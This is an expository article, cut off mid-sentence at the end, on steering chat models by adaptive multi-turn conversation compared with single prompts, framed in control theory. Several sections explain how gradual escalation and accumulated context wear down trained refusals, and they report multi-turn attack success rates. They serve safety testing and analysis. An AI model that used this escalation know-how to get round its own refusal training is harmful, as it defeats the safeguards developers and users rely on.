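# Steering a language model through adaptive conversation compared with a single prompt

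## A conversation as a control loop

Steering a language model means choosing its input so that the output has some wanted property, such as a certain length or tone. One can do this with a single message, or through a conversation, reading each reply before writing the next message, as people do when a chatbot's first draft is too stiff and they ask for something looser. Such a conversation has the structure of a feedback loop, and since 2023 a number of researchers have studied it with control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that deals with making a system behave as intended. It is still an open question whether conversation can produce replies that no single message could, or only reaches them sooner. If some behaviour appears only in conversation, safety tests that use single messages will miss it.

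### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of usually tens of thousands of entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. This step, called sampling, is normally random, so the same message can get a different reply each time. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token.

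A model's context is the sequence it takes as input. The network has no other memory of the conversation. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) point out in *Taming AI Bots* that, sampling aside, it responds to a given context in the same way no matter when that context arrives. A chat model appears to remember because the software around it puts the exchange so far back into the context at every turn, with markers to show who wrote what. The model's own replies therefore become part of its next input, so if its second reply was chatty, that text is in the context when it produces the third.

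A model that has only learned to predict text will continue almost anything, so developers train it further before release. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) outlines the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a second model on human judgements of the first model's outputs, then adjust the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. They also use this and related methods to teach the model to refuse some requests. The training shifts the probabilities of the model's outputs, but these still depend on the context, so the model can refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. With random sampling, it can even answer on a second try of the same message.

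Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Testers usually start with a list of goals that the model ought to refuse and apply some method to each one. A judge (a person, a program or another language model) then decides whether the reply counts as a success for the attacker. The success rate is the share of goals that end in success. It depends on the method, the leniency of the judge and the query budget, which is the number of times the testers may call the model. A model is much easier to attack if testers reach a 60% success rate with one call per goal than if they need five hundred calls per goal to reach the same rate.

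### Open and closed loops

MIT's course page *What is Control Theory?* uses a toaster as its example of an open loop. The toaster runs for the time on the dial regardless of what is in it, so frozen bread may come out half thawed while another loaf burns at the same setting. A thermostat instead measures the temperature of the room, compares it with the temperature on the dial, and switches the heater on or off accordingly, so the heater runs longer when a window is open. The toaster's timer would work well, though, if every slice of bread were the same.

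The controller sets the system's inputs, which are the actions taken on it. In a toaster the controller is the timer, and in a heating system it is the thermostat. The output is the quantity we care about, such as the browning of the bread or the temperature of the room. The state is everything about the system's present condition that affects what it will do next, such as the heat already stored in the walls. Feedback means that the controller uses a measurement of the output to set the next input. A loop is closed if it has feedback and open if it doesn't.

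In a chat, the system is the target model, the language model that somebody wants to steer. The controller is the person, script, or second language model that writes the messages. The inputs are the messages, the state is the context, and the output is some measurable property of the reply.

Unlike the toaster, a language model has a loop of its own, because every token it produces goes back into its context. Soatto and colleagues also call this feedback. This inner loop runs whether or not anybody reads the replies. Below, "open loop" and "closed loop" describe only the controller, so a script that ignores every reply is open loop even though those replies shape later ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is also a loop, as Nosrati and colleagues describe it, with human judgements as the signal. It runs during training and changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine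 its probabilities, whereas a conversation changes only the context.

### Prompting as control

The control-theoretic view of prompting dates from May 2023, when Soatto and colleagues asked whether a person can bring a chatbot to any state by choosing the right prompts. A few months earlier, a company had restricted access to a public chatbot that users had talked into spooky and outrageous remarks. A weak version of the claim is nearly trivial, since random sampling gives almost any text some tiny probability of appearing, so they called a bot controllable only if some input leads to the wanted output almost surely. Under their assumptions about well-trained bots, the answer was yes for meaningful sentences. They concluded that a skilled adversary could steer a bot to any state, and that its designer could use the same mathematics to keep it out of unwanted ones. Their model included turn-taking,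 with the human as controller, but their argument was deductive, and their experiments tested assumptions about how models represent meaning, not actual conversations.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured a much smaller version of the question. For each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 8 to 32 tokens long, they searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed in front of the passage, would make one chosen token the model's next output. When the chosen token was the one that came next in the source, they found such a prompt more than 97% of the time, on models of 7 and 40 billion parameters. When they drew the chosen token evenly from the whole range between most and least likely, the figure for one of the smaller models fell to about 46%. These experiments covered only one input and one token of output, and they left the dynamics of chatbots to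 later work.

A third framework from 2023, by Luo and colleagues, did treat several rounds of prompting as one optimal control problem, but later papers disagree about which kind of control it is. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) calls it "akin to open-loop control", while *Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (2025) likens it to a feedback control system because each prompt responds to gaps in the previous reply. Open-loop and feedback control are easy to confuse here because prompting can be "multi-round" whether or not later messages depend on the replies. In a February 2026 review, Nosrati and colleagues still classed prompt engineering as open loop, though they noted that real users refine and correct over many turns and that standard benchmarks do not capture this.

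By then the work on dialogue had started. In January 2026 Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, gave a formal definition of a conversation as a control process, along with a way to estimate what a given model can reach within it. In September Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ran 19 models through a loop of drafting and revision. A program checked each draft against exact requirements, such as a word count or words that had to appear, and reported every remaining violation, for up to eight revisions. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the weakest model to 99.8% for the strongest, so a flawless report of the error was some way from guaranteeing its correction. (Jiang and colleagues use "controller" for the model that revises. In the vocabulary above, the checking program plays that part and the revising model is the target.)

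### The dialogue process

The definition that Cheng and colleagues give is short. A conversation starts from some initial text, x₀. At each turn the controller supplies an input u, and the model's next reply is

xₜ = φ(xₜ₋₁, …, x₀; uₜ₋₁, …, u₀).

Here φ stands for the target model together with its sampling method. The formula expresses the point about context: the reply at turn t depends on every earlier reply and every earlier input, and may involve chance as well. A second function, the readout map h, turns the reply into a measured value,

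yₜ = h(xₜ).

The readout can be anything that assigns a value to a text. A readout of length counts characters. A judge in a red-teaming test is a readout with two possible values, success and failure.

Formality is a harmless example, and one of the properties Cheng and colleagues tested. The controller asks for a very short story with a certain degree of formality, and the readout is a separate neural network that scores the text between 0 and 100%. In one run, the controller asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, for 76.19% formality and gave it five example sentences of different formality. The first reply, in which a woman arrived at a station, checked her ticket and boarded the train, scored 64.04%, so y₁ was 64.04. The controller used this score to write the next input, u₁, which said the text was too informal, gave the requested and measured figures, and asked for another try. The second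 reply, in which the woman presented her ticket and took a seat, scored 76.31%, and the run ended. Other runs overshot or never settled.

Cheng and colleagues use "state" to mean only the latest reply. The term more usually covers everything about the past that still affects the future, which for a chat model is the entire context. Bhargava and colleagues use this broader definition, with the state as a sequence that grows with every token.

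The two formulas determine the reachable set, which is all the values yₜ that some sequence of inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ can produce from a given start x₀. The definition only requires that a suitable sequence exist, and Cheng and colleagues set aside the problem of finding it. A controller could write all the inputs down beforehand, or compute each one from the last measurement, as in the story about the train. The formulas for φ and h are the same in both cases.

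### Four ways of choosing the messages

Experiments on steering differ mostly in what the controller gets to see before it has to commit itself.

| Arrangement | What the controller sends | What the controller sees, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | One message; the first reply counts as the result | Nothing before sending |
| Scripted conversation | Several messages, written in advance | Nothing that affects the messages; the script goes on whatever the replies are |
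| Adaptive conversation | Several messages, each written after the last reply | All replies so far, before each new message |
| Feedback across attempts | A fresh prompt or a fresh conversation each time | The results of finished attempts, before starting the next |

For the formality goal, a single prompt is one request for a 76% formal story. In a scripted conversation, the controller might ask for a story and then ask for a more formal version, regardless of what the model wrote first. The run with the woman at the station was an adaptive conversation. With feedback across attempts, the controller would read the 64% formal story, close the chat, and open a new one with a better-worded request.

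In an adaptive conversation, both the controller and the target model can use what happened earlier, because the model's failed drafts stay in its context. When each attempt starts a new chat, only the controller keeps that history. In a red-teaming test, this means an earlier refusal is no longer in the model's context to influence its next reply.

The arrangements can also be combined, since an attempt can itself be a scripted or an adaptive conversation, and a single prompt can be the result of many rounds of feedback. The ten-token prompts of Bhargava and colleagues each work in a single pass, but the researchers found most of the longer ones with an algorithm that repeatedly proposes changes to a prompt, tests the candidates on the model and keeps the best. The search uses feedback across many attempts, and anyone can then send the resulting prompt once.

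### What "multi-turn beats single-turn" can mean

If a study reports that five-turn conversations reach the requested formality far more often than single prompts do, at least three different things could explain the result.

Extra turns may help even without feedback. After the first message, the model has a draft in its context, and making an existing text more formal may well be easier than getting the tone right from scratch. A script gets that benefit too. The benefit may instead come from adapting to the replies. If the draft scores 64% for formality, the controller asks for more, whereas at 90% it would ask for less. A script can't adjust its request to the score.

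The third possibility is that a conversation succeeds more often only because it gets more attempts. Suppose a single prompt lands close enough to the target 10% of the time. If a five-turn conversation counts as a success whenever any of its five replies lands, and each reply is an independent attempt with the same 10% chance, its success rate is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The conversation looks about four times as good as the prompt even though the feedback has had no effect. Real replies within one conversation are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but having five chances instead of one would still favor the conversation. For the same reason, a curve of cumulative success by round, which Jiang and colleagues plot for their 19 models, can only stay level or rise. To isolate the effect of feedback, they ran a separate experiment in which they held the draft fixed, varied only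 the requested change in word count, and measured how closely the model's edit followed the request.

A stopping rule can also introduce feedback. If a conversation ends as soon as the score is right, the replies determine when it stops, even if every message only asks the model to try again. A script is fully open loop only if someone decides beforehand which reply will count.

A similar ambiguity arises in red-teaming with gradual escalation, where an attacker makes a series of requests, each a small step from the model's last reply, until reaching something the model would refuse if asked directly. The small steps may be enough on their own, in which case a prepared script should succeed about as often as an attacker who adapts. Or the attack may depend on someone adjusting each step to what the model has just produced. The two possibilities call for different defences, because a developer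 can collect scripts and train against them far more easily than against an attacker who improvises.

Telling these apart requires giving each method the same number of calls to the target model. With five calls per goal, a tester could compare a five-turn adaptive conversation, a fixed five-turn script, one prompt sent five times, and five single prompts, each rewritten in light of the last result. The same judge would have to score all four, using either the last reply in every arm or the best of five in every arm.

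## What feedback can add in principle

In the notation of Cheng and colleagues, the reachable set of a conversation is

R(x₀, U, t) = { y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ in U give yₜ = y }.

U is the set of messages the controller may send, and t is the number of turns. If the readout is formality, the reachable set R(x₀, U, 1) contains every score that one message can produce from the start x₀, and R(x₀, U, 4) contains every score possible after the fourth message. The reachable set depends only on x₀, U and t, so two controllers that share all three have the same reachable set, even if only one of them reads the replies.

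For a deterministic model, which always gives the same reply to the same context, reading the replies doesn't expand what a person can reach. A short argument shows this, even though someone who reads the replies seems able to do things that a script can't.

### Replaying a conversation

Suppose the target model runs at temperature zero, and someone gets it to write a story of exactly fifty words after four messages. They then open a new chat with the same start and send the same four messages in the same order, without looking at the replies. The first reply depends only on the start and the first message, so it is identical to the original. The second depends on the start, the first reply and the first two messages, which are all unchanged, so it is identical too. The same reasoning applies to the third and fourth replies, so this fixed script of four messages produces the same fifty-word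 story.

The textbook result, stated in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming* (2015), is that in deterministic problems "open loop is as good as closed loop". Atanasov's *Markov Decision Processes* adds that a fixed (open-loop) plan is a feedback (closed-loop) rule that ignores what it observes, so the best fixed plan can never beat the best feedback rule.

The argument holds however the controller chose its messages, even at random, because every finished conversation contains one particular list of them. It also holds when the controller quotes the model's own words back to it. A script can include the same quotation, and a deterministic model will have written those words by the time the script sends them. But the scriptwriter has to know the words in advance, and often the only way to learn them is to have the conversation first.

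In practice, the same messages don't always produce the same replies. The network has no memory apart from its context, but a chat service may add the date, notes from earlier chats, or search results to that context, and the developer may replace the model. Even at temperature zero, small rounding differences on shared hardware can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the reply can then differ too.

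The conclusion is also narrow, because each script fits one model, one start and one goal. Cheng and colleagues call a system controllable on a set of outputs if it can reach all of them from every start, using different inputs for different starts if necessary. Someone who is good at revising might turn each of a thousand different opening drafts into a fifty-word text using the same method. Doing this with scripts could take a thousand of them, and someone would have to know which one to send.

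### When the replies are random

Chat models normally sample their replies, so almost any text has some tiny chance of appearing, and the set of possible outputs is too large to be very useful. Soatto and colleagues therefore also define a smaller set of only the sentences that the model reaches with probability at least θ.

Feedback doesn't enlarge the generous set. If an adaptive conversation has succeeded once, sending the same messages again as a fixed script has a nonzero, though possibly tiny, chance of drawing the same replies. With enough luck, a script can therefore reach whatever an adaptive controller can.

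The luck a fixed script needs is easiest to see in an artificial case where a chat model hosts a quiz. The model draws three questions, each at random from a list of ten with ten different answers, and prints a line of congratulation only if the player gets all three right. A player who reads the questions and knows the answers succeeds every time with four messages, one to start the quiz and three answers. If the messages are written in advance, each answer has a 1 in 10 chance of fitting its question, so the script succeeds on average once in 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 runs. With k equally likely replies at each of n turns, and a different message needed for each reply, the script's chance of success is 1/kⁿ.

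The congratulation is in the reachable set for both the script and the attentive player. The script's probability of succeeding at least once in N runs is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which passes 95% at N = 2,995, or nearly 12,000 messages. The attentive player gets the same result with four.

The factor of 1,000 in the quiz is the number of different lists of answers the attentive player might send. More generally, suppose a controller follows a fixed rule and sends at most M different lists of messages across all the replies the model might give. Each successful conversation uses one of those lists, so at least one list accounts for 1/M or more of the controller's success probability. Sending that list as a script succeeds at least that often, because the model's replies to given messages have the same probabilities whoever sends them. The best script therefore succeeds at least 1/M as often as the adaptive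 controller. With a deterministic model M is 1, so the best script does at least as well as the controller, which is the replay argument. In the quiz M is 1,000, and the best script succeeds exactly 1/1,000 as often as the attentive player, the lowest rate the bound allows.

M also depends on what the controller sees. Suppose it sees only the judge's verdict of success or failure, not the replies, and the conversation ends at the first success. Every message after the first then follows a verdict of failure, so the controller's rule produces one fixed list of messages and M is 1. A script scored on the best reply it gets would do just as well with any target model. For feedback within a conversation to help, the controller needs the text of the replies, or at least a graded score.

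The quiz is an extreme case because no message suits two questions. In ordinary use, many messages suit almost any reply. For example, "make it shorter" works on nearly every draft that is too long. If one message fitted eight of the ten possible replies at each turn, a script would succeed with probability 0.8³, about 51%, and five runs would be enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. A scriptwriter may also be able to let the target model choose, by listing an answer for each possible question and asking the model to use the one that applies. The example rules this out, but a real model might comply. How much an adaptive controller gains therefore depends on how often different replies call for different messages, which only experiments on actual models can measure.

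### The value of information

Control theorists call the gain from observing a system the value of information. A standard classroom example, used by both MIT OpenCourseWare and Atanasov, is a two-game chess match. In each game the player chooses either timid play, which draws with probability p_d and otherwise loses, or bold play, which wins with probability p_w and otherwise loses. If the score is tied after two games, the players continue until someone wins a game. The player must then play boldly, because timid play can't win.

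Take p_w = 0.45 and p_d = 0.9. There are four plans that the player could fix before the match. Playing timid twice wins the match with probability p_d²p_w, about 36%. The other three plans all come to 42.5% at these values. A player who looks at the score can do better by playing boldly in the first game and after that playing timid only when ahead. By Atanasov's formula this wins with probability

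p_d·p_w + p_w·[(1 − p_d)·p_w + p_w·(1 − p_w)] ≈ 0.537.

So a player who loses more bold games than they win can still win more than half of their matches. The whole gain over the fixed plan of bold then timid comes from matches in which the player loses the first game. The fixed plan then plays timid, which can no longer save the match, while a player who knows the score plays boldly, wins with probability 0.45 and then wins the tie-break with probability 0.45. The player loses the first game 55% of the time, so the value of information here is 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.45, or about 11 percentage points. Each final score the player can reach by responding to the score is also possible under some fixed plan.

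The best feedback rule is harder to find than the best fixed plan, because there are more rules to search. The chess match has 4 fixed plans and 16 feedback rules. For a system with ten states, ten possible inputs and four steps, Atanasov counts 10⁴ fixed plans and 10³¹ feedback rules. A common compromise, open-loop feedback control, is to compute a fixed plan, carry out its first step, look at the new state, and compute a new plan. Atanasov describes this as better than sticking to one plan and much less computation than finding the best feedback rule. People do something similar in a chat when they have a rough idea of the next few messages and change it after each reply.

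*Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) gives an upper bound, under fairly weak assumptions, on how much closed-loop control can reduce the expected cost compared with the best open-loop plan. The bound depends on the mutual information between the inputs and the path the system takes. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much you learn about one thing by seeing the other. A fixed script has no mutual information with the path, because it is the same whatever the model replies. In the quiz, each right answer picks out one question of ten, which takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so three answers carry about ten bits. A controller could read every reply and still gain little if its messages would have been much the same anyway.

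The textbook equality for deterministic systems assumes that the controller knows how the system behaves. Nobody can fully predict a language model's replies, so a model at temperature zero may surprise its user about as much as a random one. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, studied systems that the controller does not fully know, including linear ones with unknown parameters. They found that the best policy involves caution and probing, neither of which a controller with full knowledge would need. Caution helps because a strong input may go wrong if the controller is mistaken about the system. Probing means choosing an input partly for what the response will reveal. Someone who asks a chatbot for a rough first draft to see how it interprets the request is probing, and the draft is useful even if they throw it away.

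### The adaptivity gap

The chess example is a single case. To measure how large the advantage of reacting can be across a whole class of problems, the theoretical computer scientists Dean, Goemans and Vondrák proposed the adaptivity gap in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (2008). Each instance of a problem has a ratio between the expected value of the best adaptive policy and that of the best non-adaptive policy. The adaptivity gap is the largest such ratio over all instances (strictly, the supremum).

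In their problem, someone packs items into a knapsack that holds a total size of 1. The value of each item is known, but its size is random and becomes known only when the item goes in. Packing stops at the first item that doesn't fit, and that item adds no value. One of their examples has three items, each worth 1. Item 1 has size 0.2 or 0.6 with equal chances, item 2 always has size 0.8, and item 3 has size 0.4 or 0.9 with equal chances. The best fixed order gives an average value of 1.5. An adaptive packer puts in item 1 first and sees its size. If the size is 0.2, the packer adds item 2, which fits exactly. If it is 0.6, the packer tries item 3, which fits half the time. This gives an average value of 1.75, so the ratio of adaptive to fixed value in this example is 7/6.

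Dean and colleagues proved that for the knapsack the ratio never exceeds 4, and they gave instances where it comes arbitrarily close to 5/4. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, raised the lower bound on the worst-case ratio to about 1.37. They also showed that the worst-case ratio is between 2 and 8.47 in a harsher version, where an overflow forfeits everything packed so far. In that version, the best policy with one look at the knapsack earns at most 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69, times as much as the best policy with none. In the quiz, each of the three looks is worth a factor of ten. Prompting a language model is one of their examples of a setting where every look takes time and money. They remark that the benefits of repeated follow-up questions are often small, but they offer this as motivation and did not measure it.

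Work on stochastic probing, where a controller has a limited budget for testing uncertain items, helps explain why the gap is modest for a knapsack and enormous for the quiz. *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing* (Bradac, Singla and Zuzic, 2019) gives the example of a kidney exchange, in which each test shows whether a possible match between two people exists. According to the paper, the gap can be arbitrarily large without restrictions on the goal or on the permitted tests. It is exactly 2 if the goal is monotone and submodular, meaning that an extra find never hurts and adds less the more one already has, and if the controller may always stop testing early.

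Their proof turns an adaptive strategy into a blind one. The adaptive strategy is a tree in which each node is a test and each branch is a result. The blind strategy picks one path at random, with the same probability that the adaptive strategy would have followed it, and runs every test on that path whatever the results. This is like resending the messages from the log of an adaptive conversation. *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing* (2016) had already shown that for such goals the blind strategy keeps at least a third of the adaptive strategy's value, and Bradac and colleagues raised that to a half.

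The quiz breaks the conditions of this theorem in two ways. First, the theorem assumes diminishing returns, but the host congratulates the player only for getting all three answers right, so a third right answer adds value only after two others. If the host gave a point for each right answer instead, the attentive player would score 3 and the script 0.3 on average, a ratio of 10 instead of 1,000. That ratio is still far more than 2 because the theorem also assumes that items are independent and that the controller learns each outcome only by testing the item, whereas the host shows each question before the player has to answer. In any chat, the controller likewise reads each reply before committing to the next message, so the theorem does not guarantee that scripted conversations come within a factor of 2 of adaptive ones.

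Restrictions on the order or combination of steps can also widen the gap. *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (2026) constructs a probing problem with rules about which items can be tested together and which can be kept. In this problem, the gap grows without limit as the number of items grows, though only about as fast as the square of that number's logarithm.

All this suggests that feedback should matter most for steering when a late success depends on getting several earlier steps exactly right. Revising a story for length is probably not like that, since a poor second draft can still lead to a good third one.

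### From a script to a single prompt

The replay argument shows that, for a deterministic model, a script of several messages can reach everything in R(x₀, U, 4) that an adaptive conversation can. It does not show that a single prompt can do the same, which would require R(x₀, U, 1) to contain all of R(x₀, U, 4). The fourth reply in a conversation depends on three earlier replies that the model wrote. To produce the same reply, a single prompt has to contain something that has the same effect as those three.

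Pasting a whole conversation into one message keeps the words but changes the context, because the software marks all of it as coming from the user. The model may treat a draft from the user differently from one of its own. Developers who call a model directly can often fill in its earlier turns too and send the complete conversation in one call. The context and the probabilities of the next reply are then the same as in the original conversation, but the input is no longer a single user message.

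A quite different message might also lead to the same output. Soatto and colleagues postulate that every sentence a well-trained model generates has at least one input that leads to it. Testing this by exhaustive search would be, in their words, "trivial in theory but impossible in practice". The claim remains a postulate, although researchers have since tried packing particular conversations into one prompt.

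In the quiz example, a user could ask the model in a single prompt to write an entire imaginary game, with both the host's and the player's lines, ending in the congratulation. Whether that counts as success depends on the readout. A program that searches the reply for the congratulation would accept it, but a judge checking whether the player beat the quiz would not.

### Three meanings of "can reach"

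In the weakest sense, a method can reach an output if some permitted input gives that output a probability above zero. By the replay argument, scripts and adaptive conversations can reach the same outputs in this sense, with or without random sampling. With sampling, single prompts can reach almost all of them too, because one prompt gives almost any text some tiny probability unless the software discards the least likely tokens.

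A more useful sense is that the output is likely on one run. The same argument applies here if the model is deterministic, since the right script works every time. If the model samples, an adaptive controller could succeed up to M times as often as the best script, and a single prompt may do better or worse than either.

Cheng and colleagues' method for estimating reachable sets falls somewhere between these two senses. They divide the possible measurements into N bins, draw inputs at random, and ignore any bin that comes up with probability below a threshold p. To find all the other bins with confidence 1 − δ, they need max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)) sampled conversations. With ten bins and both p and δ at 0.05, that is 104. The guarantee depends on how they draw the inputs, however. If someone sampled the quiz with random answers, the congratulation would turn up once in 1,000 runs and fall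 below the threshold, although an attentive player gets it every time.

The third sense is that someone can find a working input within a query budget. Soatto and colleagues touch on this when they suggest shortening the horizon, for example to "a work day of the prompt engineer". Most published red-teaming success rates measure this. A rate of zero can mean that the output is unreachable or only that the search was poor.

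The replay argument doesn't settle this third sense even for a deterministic model. Suppose the quiz host always asks the same three questions, but the player doesn't know which. One script of answers would then win every time. Someone who tries scripts at random without reading any replies, and never repeats one, needs 950 of the 1,000 possible scripts for a 95% chance of hitting it. A player who reads each question before answering needs one run. A player who only reads the log afterwards needs two, provided the host asks all three questions even after a wrong answer: the first to learn the questions and the second to send the right answers as a script. Feedback across attempts does nearly as well here as feedback within the conversation, but it wouldn't help if the host drew new questions for every game.

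## The conversation history as a state that drifts

The quiz host in the earlier example draws its questions from the same lists however the game is going, but a chat model's replies depend much more on what has already happened. Because its replies stay in the context, a model that has just declined a request is more likely to decline a similar one, and a model that has gone along with something is more likely to go along with a little more. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) describes this effect simply enough to calculate with. The paper is about whether training can make a model safe against every prompt, but its mathematics also gives a fairly exact meaning to the idea that a conversation has a state that can drift.

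### A blend of two sources

A language model gives every possible text a probability. Wolf and colleagues write that probability as a weighted blend,

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

Here P₊ is a well-behaved source of text, P₋ is an ill-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any context. They assume a function that scores each sentence from −1 to +1 for one kind of behaviour, such as politeness, and require the average score of P₋ to be at most some negative number γ, whatever text comes first.

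A model learns from many kinds of text, which can always be sorted into two groups, so the argument doesn't require the network itself to contain two such parts. The argument depends on the later assumption that the two groups stay recognisably different.

The weights α and 1 − α apply to whole texts, so the weights for the next sentence depend on what is already in the context. If the context is s, the next sentence comes from the ill-behaved source with probability

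w(s) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − α)/α) · P₊(s)/P₋(s)].

This is Bayes' rule: text that would be more typical of the ill-behaved source raises w, and text more typical of the well-behaved source lowers it. The arithmetic is easier in log-odds, the logarithm of w/(1 − w), because the effects of the sentences then add up:

log-odds after n sentences = log(α/(1 − α)) + Σᵢ log [P₋(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁) / P₊(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁)].

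At zero, the two sources are equally likely to supply the next sentence. A well-trained model starts far below zero, and each sentence from the user or the model then adds a positive or negative amount.

### A refusal and a concession

Suppose a developer has trained a film chatbot not to give away endings. P₊ is then a source of text that keeps endings secret, and P₋ is one that reveals them. Say the odds of P₋ start at 1 to 100, or −4.6 in natural log-odds. If a user asks who the murderer is, the odds don't change, because both sources are equally likely to have produced that question.

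If the chatbot declines, and such a refusal is 20 times as likely from the discreet source, the odds fall to 1 to 2,000, or −7.6 in log odds. If it instead reveals that the murderer was at the dinner, and such a hint is ten times as likely from the spoiling source, the odds rise to 1 to 10, or −2.3. A second hint of the same strength makes the odds even. The next sentence then has a 50% chance of coming from the spoiling source, compared with about 9% after one hint and 0.05% after the refusal.

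It would be natural to infer that a long enough conversation drifts towards spoilers by itself, but the formula doesn't imply that. If the chatbot samples its replies from its own blend, the average weight after a reply equals the weight before it:

Σₐ P(a | s) · w(s) P₋(a | s) / P(a | s) = w(s) Σₐ P₋(a | s) = w(s).

Most replies shift the odds slightly towards discretion and a few shift them much further the other way, so the average change is zero. Single conversations still wander, and they tend to settle on one side or the other. To change the average, somebody has to add text that the chatbot would not have produced itself or choose which of its replies to keep, and a controller can do both.

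### How long a single prompt has to be

Wolf and colleagues then ask how much text it takes to bring out the ill-behaved source. They assume that the sources are β-distinguishable, meaning that in a text written by the ill-behaved source, every further sentence adds more than β to the log-odds on average, however long the text already is. A text of n such sentences therefore adds more than βn on average, and at least one particular text must do as well as the average. The log-odds start at roughly −log(1/α), so a text a little longer than log(1/α)/β sentences overcomes the starting deficit. Their Theorem 1 makes this exact. For any ε above zero there is a prompt of

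(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε, so the model behaves almost as badly as the ill-behaved source.

The prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Training that makes a behaviour a thousand times rarer adds 6.9/β sentences to the prompt, and the argument fails only if training removes the behaviour completely (α = 0). A developer could also generate n replies and send the one that scores best, but this adds just log(n)/β sentences to the guaranteed length. By Theorem 1, for any behaviour that training has left in the model, some single prompt makes it likely on one run. The proof doesn't give a practical way to find that prompt, because it samples the prompt from P₋, which nobody can access directly in a real model.

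### What a conversation costs

In a conversation the model also writes part of the context. Theorem 3 covers this case. Let qᵢ be the user's messages, aᵢ the model's n replies, and |·| the length in sentences. The user's messages are long enough, with probability 1 − δ, if together they come to

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) + Σᵢ [ (β′/β)|aᵢ| + (σ/β)√(n|aᵢ|/δ) + 1 ]

sentences. The part before the sum is the length from Theorem 1. The number β′ is an upper limit on how much an average sentence from the well-behaved source takes off the log-odds. Every sentence the model writes can set the user back by β′, and the user needs β′/β sentences to make up for it. The square root allows for replies that set the user back by more than the average, with σ² limiting how much they vary. The 1 is a sentence of the unwanted kind that the user adds at each turn to keep the two sources apart.

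Wolf and colleagues estimated β = 20 and β′ = 30 for one model and one behaviour, and values of log(1/α) up to 30. With ε = 0.1 and log(1/α) = 30, the single prompt has to be (30 + 2.3 + 1.4)/20, or about 1.7 sentences long. A prompt this short is enough even though α is only about one in ten trillion, because at β = 20 each sentence multiplies the odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million.

Suppose instead that the user talks to the model, and the model writes 15 sentences along the way. The β′/β term adds 1.5 × 15 = 22.5 sentences. If the model wrote those 15 sentences in five replies of three, and we use their estimate σ² = 50 and allow a 10% chance of failure, the remaining terms add almost 27 more. The guaranteed length is then about 51 sentences, or 30 times the length of the single prompt.

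The 30-fold ratio compares two upper limits on the length needed, since both lengths are sufficient but much shorter texts might work in either case. The theorems therefore don't show that a single prompt is 30 times as efficient as a conversation.

Theorem 3 also assumes that the model's replies come from the well-behaved source. That is reasonable when a user repeats the same blunt request and the model keeps declining, because the refusals accumulate in the context and the user has to outweigh them. Gradual escalation is designed to avoid this. If the model goes along with a small request, its reply may increase the log-odds instead of reducing them. In the film example, the chatbot's own hints brought the odds to even after the user had asked one neutral question. If all 15 of the model's sentences were typical of the ill-behaved source, they would add about 15 × 20 = 300 to the log-odds,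 ten times the starting deficit. Real escalation would fall somewhere between this case and the one Theorem 3 assumes. No theorem in the paper covers it, but the log-odds formula does, as long as one can say how typical each reply is of either source.

On this account, a conversation doesn't reach behaviour that a single prompt can't reach, because the two differ only in who writes the text that shifts the odds. Someone who sends one prompt has to write all of it, whereas in a conversation the model may write most of it. (This leaves aside the markers that show who wrote what.)

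### Estimates from a 2023 model

The estimates come from Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta released in 2023. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the two sources from the model, so they used stand-ins. For the behaviour they called agreeableness, P₊ was the chat model itself and P₋ was a copy they had fine-tuned on statements showing the opposite trait. They sampled texts from the copy and measured how much the two models' probabilities for each further sentence differed.

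Across the behaviours they tested, β ranged from 5 to 20 and log(1/α) from 18 to 30. With the values least favourable to the user, the guaranteed prompt is 6.7 sentences long instead of 1.7. They also gave the chat model increasingly long samples from the copy and classified its replies by hand. Fitting these measurements gave a log(1/α)/β of 3, and the replies did turn after about three sentences.

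The same experiment shows how loose the guarantees are. The paper's Theorem 2 covers the case where a developer puts a safety prompt before every conversation. With the estimates above, even a one-sentence safety prompt adds 3.6 sentences to the guaranteed length, but in the experiment the default safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

When they repeated the measurements on the version of Llama 2 without chat training, β was about five times smaller. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback may make an unwanted behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from the wanted one, in which case a shorter text would bring it out. All these values describe one 13-billion-parameter model from 2023, and the theory does not predict how they should differ in models with other training.

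### Changing the history and keeping the question

Changing what came before a question while keeping the question the same tests whether history matters in this way. Li, Zhang and colleagues did this in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (ICML 2026). In the main runs, a second language model acted as controller and held adaptive conversations of up to seven turns with five models from 2024 and early 2025. The success rate was between 74% and 96%, counting only replies that the judge, GPT-4o, scored 5 on a scale of 1 to 5.

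For the test of history, they took the earlier part of a conversation and altered it in several ways before asking the same final question:

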